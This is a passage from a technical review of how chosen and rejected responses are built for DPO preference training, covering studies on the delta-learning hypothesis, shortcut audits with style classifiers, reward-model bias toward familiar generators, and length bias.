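Training on the best weak pairs worked as well as training on the original data. Labels based on model size were also good enough, since GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of them, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave a score of 62.9.

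Qwen 2.5 3B was weaker than the student on average, but the gap varied widely by subject. It scored 63.1 on MATH, compared with the student's 31.2, so in mathematics the chosen responses came from a much stronger model. More than a third of the student's total gain also came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where its score rose from 12.2 to 36.1. The clearest evidence is the smaller Qwen pair's result on GSM8K. The 1.5B model scored 66.2, well below the student's 76.0, but training the student to prefer its answers to those of the 0.5B model raised the student's score to 79.8.

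Geng and colleagues varied the gap systematically by training on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and having GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses also mattered until it reached the student's level, after which better ones added little. Chosen responses from the 1.5B model, which was much weaker than the student, helped less than expected from their gap.

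Training can make the student worse even when the chosen response is better than the rejected one, as happened with the 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B pairings. In both cases, both the chosen and the rejected responses became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the student's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

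### Why a difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where a classifier is a direction $\theta$ in space. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and its true label is 1 if $\langle\theta^*, x\rangle \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. A classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and the true direction $\theta^*$. Two imperfect teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, label every input, and the student learns to prefer the first teacher's labels $y_c$ to the second's $y_r$.

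The proof uses a simplified loss, the log probability of the rejected label minus that of the chosen one. A training step on one input then moves the student in the direction $(y_c - y_r)\,x$. Inputs on which the teachers agree contribute nothing. Averaged over all inputs, the step is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(\theta_c - \theta_r)$$

with both teachers scaled to length one. The part of this step that points along $\theta^*$ is proportional to $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, where $\alpha$ is the cosine of a teacher's angle with $\theta^*$. It is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate, even if the student is more accurate than both.

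The rest of the step is noise from the teachers' mistakes. This noise is most harmful when it reinforces mistakes the student already makes, which is unlikely in high dimensions because two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Noise still accumulates, so training has to stop early enough. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the theorem guarantees that at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs can improve the student once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

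The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. If the mistakes of all three classifiers are unrelated, the best stopping point in this example raises the student from 80% to about 80.2%. But if the two teachers' mistakes point in the same direction, the subtraction cancels most of them and the student reaches about 87%. This suggests a reason to take both responses from one model family, as Geng and colleagues did, because the tendencies the two models share cancel out. The theorem doesn't establish this for language models, and it assumes that the teachers' mistakes are random relative to the student's, which is doubtful for models trained on much of the same text.

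### The case for the chosen response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen response matters most. They start from the best-fit formula derived earlier, in which training multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $(p/q)^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the source of the chosen responses and $q$ is the source of the rejected ones. Suppose two sets of rejected responses differ only in that one contains shuffled dinner lists and the other contains lists in the wrong language. The chosen source hardly ever writes either kind of list, so the ratio is close to zero for both, and replacing one set with the other barely changes the trained model.

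Their second argument concerns chosen responses that stay fixed while the current model keeps writing new rejected ones. For small $\beta$, the gradient of the DPO loss is then approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]\Big)$$

When the rejected responses are sampled from the model being trained, DPO is approximately supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The rejected responses have almost no effect on the average update. Because a model's probabilities must add up to one, pushing down each answer as often as the model gives it, with equal weight, produces no net change on average. The approximation holds while every pair has a weight near one half and gets worse as the margins grow.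 On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, and supervised fine-tuning scored 35.8. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7.

The theory doesn't show that the quality of the chosen responses limits how good the model can become. Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than its chosen responses, but at the $\beta = 0.1$ they used, the formula can overshoot $p$, as shown earlier. They also prove that DPO can't change the probability of a response missing from the data, but the proof assumes that training can adjust each response's probability separately. Real models use the same parameters for all responses, which is how Llama could learn to write 81 headings from examples with two and three.

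### Separating the two qualities

Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same student model that Geng and colleagues used. In some experiments they kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected response, and in others they kept the worst as the rejected one and varied the chosen response. The table shows the results on UltraFeedback. The last column is the average score on GSM8K and tests of general knowledge, instruction following and truthfulness.

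| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 68.3 |

On AlpacaEval 2, improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9. The gains were much closer on the other four benchmarks, at 2.9 and just over 2 points respectively. The quality of the rejected response therefore had a clear effect on this dataset, and the worst rejected responses gave the best results. On Open Assistant 2, the gains on the same four benchmarks were 2.4 and 0.3 points, which fits the paper's conclusion better.

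Even the "high" rejected responses scored 2.3 points below the best chosen responses on the reward model's scale, a fairly large gap, so the experiment can't show what happens when the two responses are nearly equal.

In another test, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses identical and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses from 1.92 to 3.54 points raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the score by 0.8. Improving the chosen responses while holding the gap roughly constant raised the score by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

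They also cite an experiment by Khaki and colleagues, who sampled several answers to each prompt and paired the best with either the worst or a random one of the rest. The two methods performed similarly. A random answer is of average quality, so the experiment compares average rejected responses with the worst ones and provides little evidence about rejected responses that are almost as good as the chosen one.

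### When the worst sample is too bad

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that proposed InfoPO, studied the same choice with far more candidates in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. A common method is to sample five answers from the student, score them with a reward model, and pair the highest with the lowest. More samples should give better chosen responses, but they also give worse rejected ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score was 45.2 with 5 samples, 46.9 with 20, 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400.

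To find out which response in the pair was responsible, they drew 200 answers per prompt and treated the scores as normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. They picked the answers nearest to five points between $\mu - 2\sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$, plus the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and trained on all 21 pairings of these seven answers. The next table shows the length-adjusted scores when the highest-scoring answer was the chosen response.

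| Score of the rejected response | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.5 | 23.8 | 6.9 | 17.6 |
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| $\mu$ | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
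| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

For all four students, the best negative was at $\mu - 2\sigma$. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie below that point, which is four or five answers out of 200. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost five points when the very worst answer replaced roughly the fifth-worst, but less than half a point when an average answer replaced it. Mistral-7B-Instruct lost less than one point with the worst answer and over five with an average one.

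In practice, *Finding the Sweet Spot* uses a simpler recipe that takes the chosen response from all the samples but the rejected one from only five. Xiao and colleagues describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, although for a normal distribution it lies on average at about $\mu - 1.2\sigma$. The recipe works anyway, which suggests that the exact position matters less than avoiding the extreme bottom. With this recipe, performance generally improved as the number of samples grew, although Llama-3-8B-Instruct's performance fell slightly between 100 and 200 samples.

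The cause of the harm is less clear. Training on pairs with the lowest-scoring answer produced the lowest training loss but not the best benchmark scores, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as overfitting to outliers. They insert the reward model's scores into the DPO loss and show mathematically that the learning signal fades as the score gap widens. Standard DPO uses only which response won, not the scores, so their argument applies only if a large score gap also makes a pair easier for the student to separate. That is plausible if the lowest-scoring answers have obvious flaws, such as repetition or a sudden stop, but the researchers don't describe them.

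### Gaps between models and gaps within pairs

A larger model doesn't always write the better answer, so the gap between two models is only a rough guide to the gap between the responses in any one pair. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the two gaps separately in *Decomposing the Delta*. The generator-level gap is the difference in ability between the models that write the chosen and rejected responses. The sample-level gap is the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair. A judge model rated the responses from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factuality, computational precision and step coherence (whether each step follows from the last).

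The student was Nemotron-8B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and the training data used 16,500 mathematics problems. Preference pairs with chosen responses from s1-7B and rejected responses from s1-3B, none checked for correctness, improved the student about as much as checked solutions from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. Supervised fine-tuning on s1-7B's solutions made the student worse. Both results agree with the delta learning hypothesis.

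Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the rejected source and used progressively stronger models for the chosen responses. The average gap in step coherence grew from 0.96 with s1-7B to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B. Scores in mathematics hardly changed, but scores in science and programming, which the training data didn't cover, kept rising. The researchers attribute this to the wider gap. But the gap widened because the chosen responses improved, so the experiment supports Pan and colleagues' view just as well.

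In another experiment, Lee and colleagues used Nemotron-4B to write all the responses and paired them in every combination of right and wrong final answers for the same 3,500 problems. The student model's mathematics score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, depending on the combination. Pairs that preferred a correct solution to a wrong one produced the largest gain, but even the reversed pairs produced some gain. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the training signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. That explains how the student can learn from pairs in which both answers are right, but it explains the reversed pairs less well, unless the wrong solutions were often better reasoned. Some of the gain may come from training on this kind of text regardless of which response is labelled as preferred, which a run with random labels would have tested.

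Sample-level gaps were more useful for selecting data. From 16,500 pairs written by s1-32B and s1-3B, the researchers selected the 5,000 with the largest gap in one quality, and repeated this for each quality. On hard mathematics problems, training on each subset gave a score within 0.65 points of the 60% achieved with the full set. Selecting on step coherence was the most consistently effective.

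### Where the disagreements come from

Geng and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so the student model can't explain their disagreement. The choice of task explains more of it. The quality of the chosen responses had its largest effect on AlpacaEval 2, which was the main measure for Pan and colleagues but only one of 11 benchmarks in the average that Geng and colleagues reported. The two groups also varied that quality differently. Geng and colleagues switched to a larger model, whereas Pan and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of several answers from different models. Picking by score also favours whatever traits the reward model scores highly, and a language model judging AlpacaEval 2 may score the same traits highly.

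The student's level explains the conflicting results for supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning hurt when the chosen responses were weaker than the student's own and helped when they were stronger. The student's level also determines whether a given pair is weak or strong, so the 72B pairs that damaged an 8B model might be useful to a larger one.

The advice to maximise the gap and the advice to avoid the worst sample apply to different pools of candidates. Lee and colleagues used a small model's ordinary attempts as rejected responses, and selecting the pairs with the widest gaps kept almost a third of them. *Finding the Sweet Spot* took the lowest-scoring of 200 answers to each prompt, a much more extreme selection. A weak model's typical answer can be far worse than the chosen response without being an outlier, and neither study tested the other's kind of rejected response.

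### Olmo 3

The Olmo 3 models are an example of these findings in a full training recipe. The team paired chosen responses from Qwen3 32B with rejected responses from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. For the version that reasons at length, further supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's responses made the student worse, while DPO on pairs containing those responses improved it. This suggests that the contrast can help even when the chosen responses come from a strong model.

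For the version that answers directly, the team also built pairs the older way, with several models answering each prompt and a judge model ranking the answers. Its first attempt used better generators but did not improve the results. Better generators raise the quality of both the chosen and the rejected responses, so the gap between them can shrink. The team fixed the data by using poorer rejected responses to widen the gap. Combining these judged pairs with the Qwen3 pairs worked better than using either kind alone.

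The Olmo 3 result qualifies the advice to concentrate on the chosen response. Pan and colleagues found little benefit from widening a gap that was already large, whereas the Olmo 3 team started with candidates that were too similar. The result doesn't settle whether one pair of models is a safe source for a whole dataset. Curci and colleagues have since questioned this, and their work is covered with the audits below.

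The team also limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected responses in its conversational data. A stronger model often writes longer answers, so widening the quality gap can also widen the length gap, and the student may learn to be wordy. Developers need to evaluate such a limit both after DPO and after the reinforcement learning that follows. A judge that favours long answers can make the limit appear to hurt performance after DPO, but the DPO model is only the starting point for reinforcement learning. The section on length bias covers a separate remedy, which is to change the loss to penalise length directly.

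## Audits of what separates chosen from rejected responses

An auditor can check a preference dataset for shortcuts by hiding the text and training a simple classifier to predict which response was chosen from a surface feature alone, such as author or formatting. If the classifier scores well, a much larger model could use the same feature to fit most of the labels without assessing quality.

*Style over Substance* applied this test to its preference judgments about descriptions of emotion. A classifier given only the names of the two systems that wrote the texts scored 65.5, and a fine-tuned judge model given the texts scored 66.5. When the researchers shuffled the system names, the classifier's score fell to 47.3, about what it would get with no information. The judge may have understood the descriptions, but its score is not evidence of this, because the classifier scored nearly as high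 without them.

### How well one feature predicts the label

Curci and colleagues derive the accuracy of the simplest possible classifier of this kind. Let $f(y)$ be 1 if a response has some feature and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier picks the response that has the feature, and tosses a coin if both have it or neither does. Its accuracy is therefore

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = P\big(f(y_w)=1,\ f(y_l)=0\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(f(y_w)=f(y_l)\big)$$

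Suppose that one model writes every chosen response and shows the feature at rate $p_c$, while another independently writes every rejected response and shows it at rate $p_r$. Then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

If the feature is more common in rejected responses, the classifier picks the response without it, so in either case the accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}|p_c - p_r|$. With rates of 0.8 and 0.3, the classifier can use the feature to pick the chosen response in 56% of pairs. In another 38%, both responses or neither have the feature, so the classifier guesses and is right half the time, which brings its accuracy to 75%.

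Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the two rates are properties of the two models. A million pairs contain the same shortcut as a thousand, and the larger dataset only makes it easier to learn.

The average over a whole dataset can also hide a shortcut. Suppose the first model boxes its final answer in 90% of mathematics problems and 10% of science problems, and the second model does the opposite. With equal numbers of both subjects, each model uses boxes half the time, and the formula gives 50%. Within each subject the formula gives 90%, and a language model can easily tell a mathematics problem from a science problem. An auditor therefore has to compute the rates separately for each kind of prompt.

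The formula also applies to corrupted text, even though Curci and colleagues assume that the two responses are independent, which string corruption violates. The chance that only the chosen response has the feature, minus the chance that only the rejected one has it, equals $p_c - p_r$ whether or not the responses are independent.

### Fluency in place of intent

The table compares three datasets of vegetarian dinner requests that differ only in their rejected responses. It shows how often a response is in fluent English and how often every dish in it is vegetarian. The rates are invented but plausible.

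| Rejected responses | Fluent: chosen / rejected | Accuracy of fluency | Vegetarian: chosen / rejected | Accuracy of "vegetarian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled copies of the chosen ones | 98% / 1% | 98.5% | 95% / 95% | 50% |
| Copies with one chicken dish | 98% / 98% | 50% | 95% / 0% | 97.5% |
| A weak model's answers | 98% / 78% | 60% | 95% / 75% | 60% |

When the rejected responses are shuffled copies of the chosen ones, fluency predicts the label almost perfectly, and whether a response follows the user's dietary restriction doesn't predict it at all. The trained model would therefore suggest meat dishes to vegetarians about as often as before, even though its training loss would be low.

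The risk with the weak model's answers is harder to notice, because the labels are mostly right and both fluency and meeting the vegetarian restriction predict them. When the rejected answer is clumsy, however, training can widen the margin through fluency alone. Once the margin is large, the pair loses most of its weight and contributes little to learning the restriction. The model then has to learn the restriction mainly from pairs in which both answers are fluent. A model that relied only on fluency would rank a polished chicken recipe above an awkwardly written list that meets the request.

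This argument has limits. Apart from the squeezing effect, a few shuffled pairs in an otherwise good dataset mostly waste computation. Fluency is also part of quality, and a developer whose model writes badly may want to train for it. The danger is greatest when fluency correlates with the intended behavior in the training data but not in use.

Researchers have tested the argument with formatting and authorship, which can separate chosen from rejected responses in the same way fluency can. No experiment here has tested it with fluency.

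### One pair of models or many

Curci and colleagues rebuilt an existing dataset, olmo2-1b-prefmix, to test whether such shortcuts affect the finished model. Its developers had collected responses from many models and used a language model to rank them. Curci and colleagues kept the prompts but paired responses from a larger and a smaller model of the same family, always labelling the larger model's response as chosen. They did this with five pairs of models, including Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, and Gemma 2 27B and 9B.

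Before this training, OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model for which the original dataset was designed, averaged 38.75% on four benchmarks of instruction following, truthfulness and mathematics. Training on the original data raised this average by 4.80 points. The five single-pair datasets changed it by between −0.88 and +0.67 points, with an average loss of 0.14. Six other models were tested on seven benchmarks. The original data improved the average for all six, while data from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B lowered it for three of the six.

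These results conflict with the claim behind the delta learning hypothesis that data from a single pair of models can match a judged, multi-model dataset. Curci and colleagues attribute the failure to surface features and offer two kinds of evidence.

In the training curves, models trained on single-pair data ranked the chosen response above the rejected one much more often than models trained on the original data, a difference of about 27%, yet they did worse on the benchmarks. Curci and colleagues call this reward hacking. Their reasoning assumes that the real quality gap between chosen and rejected responses is the same in both datasets, but different models wrote the responses, so the gap may well have changed. A wider gap would also make the pairs easier to rank.

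The other audit is a style-only classifier. The researchers recorded 11 formatting features of answers to GSM8K problems, such as bold text, numbered lists and the way an answer marks its final result, and trained a logistic regression on them to separate chosen from rejected responses. Its area under the curve, the chance that it scores a random chosen response above a random rejected one, was 83% for one pair of OLMo 2 models and 100% for another pair of generators. The chosen and rejected OLMo 2 responses were about equally long, so length can't explain why training on them produced a poor model.

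The classifier shows that the shortcut exists but not that the students used it. Curci and colleagues considered it impractical to remove the features because they vary by subject. They also give no classifier score for the original data, so it is unclear whether formatting separated those responses less well.

The size of the effect is also uncertain because the learning rate was tuned over different ranges for different datasets. High rates severely damaged the models trained on single-pair data, so the researchers extended the search to much lower rates for those datasets. This was fairer than keeping the original rates, but a model trained at a very low rate barely changes. Some of the near-zero averages may mean that the best available choice was to train as little as possible.

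### Adding more generators

The original dataset differed from the single-pair datasets in both its judge and its number of generators. To separate the two effects, Curci and colleagues mixed responses from several models without a judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark performance, drew two tiers for each prompt, and labelled the response from the higher tier as chosen. They also tried a smaller mixture of seven generators from the earlier experiments. The table shows the change in average score over seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

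| Model trained | Single pairs, average | Seven generators, mixed | Nine generators, tiered | Original data with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

For the first three models, nine generators recovered 16% to 39% of the gap between single pairs and the original data. Mistral didn't benefit. Most of the gain was in instruction following, and other scores sometimes fell. Qwen1.5-4B, for example, gained 9.11 points on the instruction-following test IFEval but lost 3.11 on GSM8K.

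The column with seven generators tests diversity more cleanly, because those models also wrote the single-pair data. Mixing them added less than 0.4 points for three students and nothing for the fourth. Some of the larger gain with nine generators may therefore come from the new models rather than from the number of generators.

The formula shows how mixing can help and why it doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier example, model A uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and always writes the chosen response, while model B uses them in 30% and always writes the rejected one, so bullet points predict 80% of the labels. If a judge instead prefers A's answer in 70% of pairs and B's in the other 30%, for reasons unrelated to bullet points, the average difference in bullet-point use between chosen and rejected responses shrinks from 0.6 to 0.24. Bullet points then predict only 62% of the labels,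 and with an even split they would do no better than chance.

The tiered dataset has no such judge. Top-tier models always write the chosen response, bottom-tier models always write the rejected one, and middle-tier models sometimes write one and sometimes the other. This overlap makes any single writing habit a less reliable sign of which response was chosen, but anyone who recognised both models in a pair could still label every pair correctly.

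Using a judge doesn't remove a real correlation between a feature and quality. If better models tend to use more headings, headings will still predict the label in a large pool. Curci and colleagues point out that this pattern reflects the models in the pool rather than the choice of one particular pair.

### Pairing a stronger model's answers with the model's own

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared ways of building pairs when the aim is to make a model refuse harmful requests. They used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. After supervised fine-tuning, each model went through DPO on 10,000 pairs built from the same safety prompts in one of seven ways:

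- In three methods, the model's own answer was always the rejected response. The chosen one came from GPT-4o, from a larger open model, or from the answer that people had preferred in the original dataset.
- In two methods, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from a pool, which held either the six models' answers or those of 11 models, including GPT-4o.
- In one method, the reward model picked the best and worst of several answers from the model being trained.
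- As a reference, the researchers used the original pairs with human labels.

They then sent each trained model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, and GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers rated 5, so lower is safer. The averages are unweighted means of the six models' scores.

| Chosen / rejected | Average of six models | Lowest to highest |
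|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer / own answer | 56.5% | 31 to 69% |
| Larger model's answer / own answer | 54.8% | 33 to 69% |
| GPT-4o's answer / own answer | 53.8% | 30 to 66% |
| Best / worst of six models' answers | 28.3% | 3 to 45% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 25.7% | 4 to 41% |
| Best / worst of 11 models' answers | 22.2% | 4 to 39% |
| Best / worst of own answers | 14.3% | 1 to 29% |

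Wang and colleagues conclude that a stronger model's answers work worst as chosen responses. However, the three methods at the top of the table are too close to rank, and answers that people had preferred did about as badly. These methods all label responses by who wrote them, and the model's own answer is always the rejected one.

Their audit fits that reading. A linear classifier separated GPT-4o's answers from the models' own with almost no overlap. The DPO training loss on these pairs dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps. When both responses came from the same model, the classifier's scores overlapped and the loss fell slowly.

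Wang and colleagues used the pairs with human-preferred answers to look for the feature responsible. In the uncorrected run, 51% of the answers were fully harmful. The share was 49% after matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses, 60% after removing formatting debris such as stray speaker labels, and 53% after keeping only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 test requests, these differences are too small to be convincing. Many other differences between chosen and rejected responses evidently remained after each correction.

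Bad labels are another possible explanation, separate from style, because nobody checked that the chosen answer was safer than the model's own. If GPT-4o and the model both refuse a harmful request, training still makes the model's refusal less likely. A reward model that ranks several of the model's own answers is more likely to choose a refusal. Having the reward model choose between GPT-4o's answer and the model's own would help to separate the effect of bad labels from that of recognisable authors. Wang and colleagues list this variant among their methods but leave it out of their results tables.

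The advantage of the model's own answers over a mixed pool also depends on the measure. On a second, cruder score based on keywords, the pool of 11 models gave safer results than the model's own answers for five of the six models and equal results for the sixth. Fixed pairing still scored poorly.

### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies find problems with data in which one source always wins, and in both, a pool of generators did better than a fixed pairing. They seem to disagree because they compare the pool with different alternatives. Curci and colleagues recommend the pool over a single pair of outside models, but never test pairs in which the student writes both responses. Wang and colleagues do test such pairs, which gave the safest results on their main measure, so the pool looks like a failure in their comparison.

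The outcomes also differ. Curci and colleagues measured instruction following, mathematics, programming and factual knowledge, while Wang and colleagues found large differences only in safety. When they built pairs from general prompts and tested commonsense reasoning and knowledge, each model's average scores under the seven methods were within about two points of one another. A refusal may be easier to imitate superficially than a correct calculation, since a model can copy GPT-4o's tone without learning which requests to refuse. But the multiple-choice tests that Wang and colleagues used may also be insensitive to any preference training.

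A developer training for general ability therefore has reason to use several generators rather than one fixed pair. For safety, the evidence favours ranking the model's own answers rather than rejecting all of them.

### What separability cannot show

A classifier that separates chosen from rejected responses may have found a shortcut or the quality that the developer wants. The formula treats both the same way. If 80% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected ones are correct, correctness predicts the label 75% of the time, as bullet points would at the same rates. A dataset that no classifier could separate would be useless, because its labels would be random. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on moderately separable data were the safest, which fits this reasoning, although they varied separability only by changing the source of the responses.

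Checks on the labels can't resolve the ambiguity either. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compares language models' internal activations for chosen and rejected responses. The two groups mostly overlap, but their centres are clearly separated. When the researchers randomly shuffled the labels, the centres coincided, which they take as proof of genuine preference structure. The check shows that the activations contain information about the labels, but it would give the same result if that information were about who or what wrote each response.

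The paper attributes the weaker separation on Anthropic-HH (also called HH-RLHF) to noisier labels. Wang and colleagues describe part of that dataset as written mainly by a single model, so the separation could also be weaker because the chosen and rejected responses there often have the same source.

The same ambiguity appears on a large scale in video generation. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined three benchmarks in which people had chosen the better of two generated videos. Without using the videos, a predictor picked whichever generator had won more often against the other in the rest of the data. It matched 77.4%, 74.1% and 78.2% of the labels. On the same pairs, VideoReward, a reward model that takes the videos as input, matched 73.2%, 69.9% and 50.6%.

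These labels correctly reflect people's judgement that some video generators are much better than others. The result means a high score on such a benchmark doesn't show whether a reward model can judge an individual video or only recognise which generator made it.

VideoReward's scores suggest that it relies partly on recognizing which generator made a video. In one benchmark, it overrated both generators that had appeared in its training data and underrated both that hadn't. People preferred videos by CogVideo, which was in the training data, in 28.1% of comparisons. VideoReward's scores implied 40.9%, close to CogVideo's win rate of 44.8% in the training data. With only four generators, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, this pattern would arise by chance one time in eight.

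Reward models for text have a similar tendency. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared how reward models ranked answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each slightly favoured answers from the model it was based on, or from the same family. Reward models trained on preference data from the Tülu project also favoured Tülu models' answers more than reward models trained on another dataset did. A reward model can therefore learn to prefer answers from the models that wrote its training data.

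### Changing one property at a time

To tell whether a reward model responds to quality or to a shortcut, a test has to change one and hold the other fixed. Li and colleagues did this by editing videos. In one of their eight edits, a program cuts a video into six segments and puts them in the wrong order. Each frame stays the same, so neither appearance nor authorship distinguishes the edited video from the original. People picked the original every time. The best of nine reward models picked it in 60.8% of cases, and six did no better than chance.

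Shuffling a video's frames is like shuffling the words in a text, but it is much more useful for training because language models have long mastered word order, whereas these reward models had not mastered frame order. Whether mechanical corruption teaches a model anything useful therefore depends on what the model can't yet do. Li and colleagues trained a new reward model on 160,000 edited pairs without any human preference labels. It then recognised 84.9% of shuffled videos from new prompts. It beat VideoReward on one benchmark of human judgments, by 60.1% to 56.3%, and did slightly to moderately worse on three others. In a human study, a video generator trained with the new model won 55.4% of its comparisons, while one trained with VideoReward won 43.3%.

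Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, applied the same principle to reward models for text. Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of pairs to an ordinary preference dataset:

1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them, and changes as little else as possible. The better version is the chosen response.
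2. The program attaches a pair of answers to an unrelated question and labels it a tie. The two dinner lists might appear under a question about the capital of Peru, which neither of them answers.

The loss for a tie is half the total loss for the crossed pairs described earlier, so it is lowest when the two rewards are equal. The same two answers should therefore get different rewards under their own question and equal rewards under the unrelated one. A reward model that scores only fluency or formatting, regardless of the question, can't do both. Crossed pairs use the same idea, but they need a second question that reverses the preference, which is harder to find than an unrelated question.

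Rewriting could introduce a new shortcut, because the language model may leave traces of its own style. Crome limits this risk by using improved answers as the chosen responses in some pairs and worsened answers as the rejected responses in others. If both kinds are equally common, picking the response that looks rewritten would be correct 50% of the time.

On RewardBench, a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B-IT scored 81.2% with standard training and 87.8% with Crome. RRM, an earlier method that also adds comparisons between answers to different questions, scored 82.5%. When the reward models scored answers one at a time, however, RRM did better than Crome on the benchmark's difficult conversations, by 69.2% to 65.8%. Adding ties to the rewritten pairs improved results in every version that Srivastava and colleagues tried. Crome also did better than standard training when the reward models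 were used to pick the best of 32 responses. GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 44.8% of cases and the standard model's in 21.9%, with ties in the rest.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, keep the original pairs and instead reduce the weight of those on which a reward model seems to be using a shortcut. Before training, simple rules produce versions of each chosen response with the same content but plainer formatting, wording or tone. During training, the program measures how much the reward margin changes when a plain version replaces the original. It averages these changes and adds a penalty for every version that falls below the rejected response. With $s$ as the resulting score, the pair's weight is

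$$w = \max(0.1,\ 1 - s)$$

Suppose the good dinner list scores 2.0 points higher than the rejected one. If it still leads by 1.7 after the bold headings are removed, the weight is 0.7. If the lead drops to 0.2, the headings accounted for most of the preference, and the weight falls to its minimum of 0.1.

On the hard part of RM-Bench, where style is a poor guide to quality, a reward model based on Qwen3-4B scored 41.3% with standard training and 50.0% with DynaCF. Guessing would score 50%, so the model with standard training preferred the wrong answer more often than the right one, and DynaCF only raised it to chance. With Qwen3-8B, DynaCF raised the score from 49.8% to 54.4%.

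When Liu and colleagues computed the weights only once, before training, the Qwen3-4B model scored 38.5% on the hard part, worse than with no weights. Recomputing them more often steadily raised the score. A pair that is harmless at the start of training can become a source of shortcuts once the model has learned to rely on formatting, so an audit of the dataset alone can miss it.

DynaCF rewrites only the chosen responses, so it can detect a model that rewards attractive headings, but it would be less likely to detect one that has learned to recognise the phrasing that marks a rejected response as synthetic.

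## How rejected responses create length bias

Length needs separate treatment from other surface features, such as bullet points, because it also directly affects the size of the DPO margin, which sums one term for every token. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B on two datasets of human comparisons in which the chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. They averaged 79.6 and 75.7 tokens in Anthropic-HH, and 37.9 and 35.2 in TL;DR, a collection of summaries of Reddit posts. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average as the responses it had learned from.

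### Three causes

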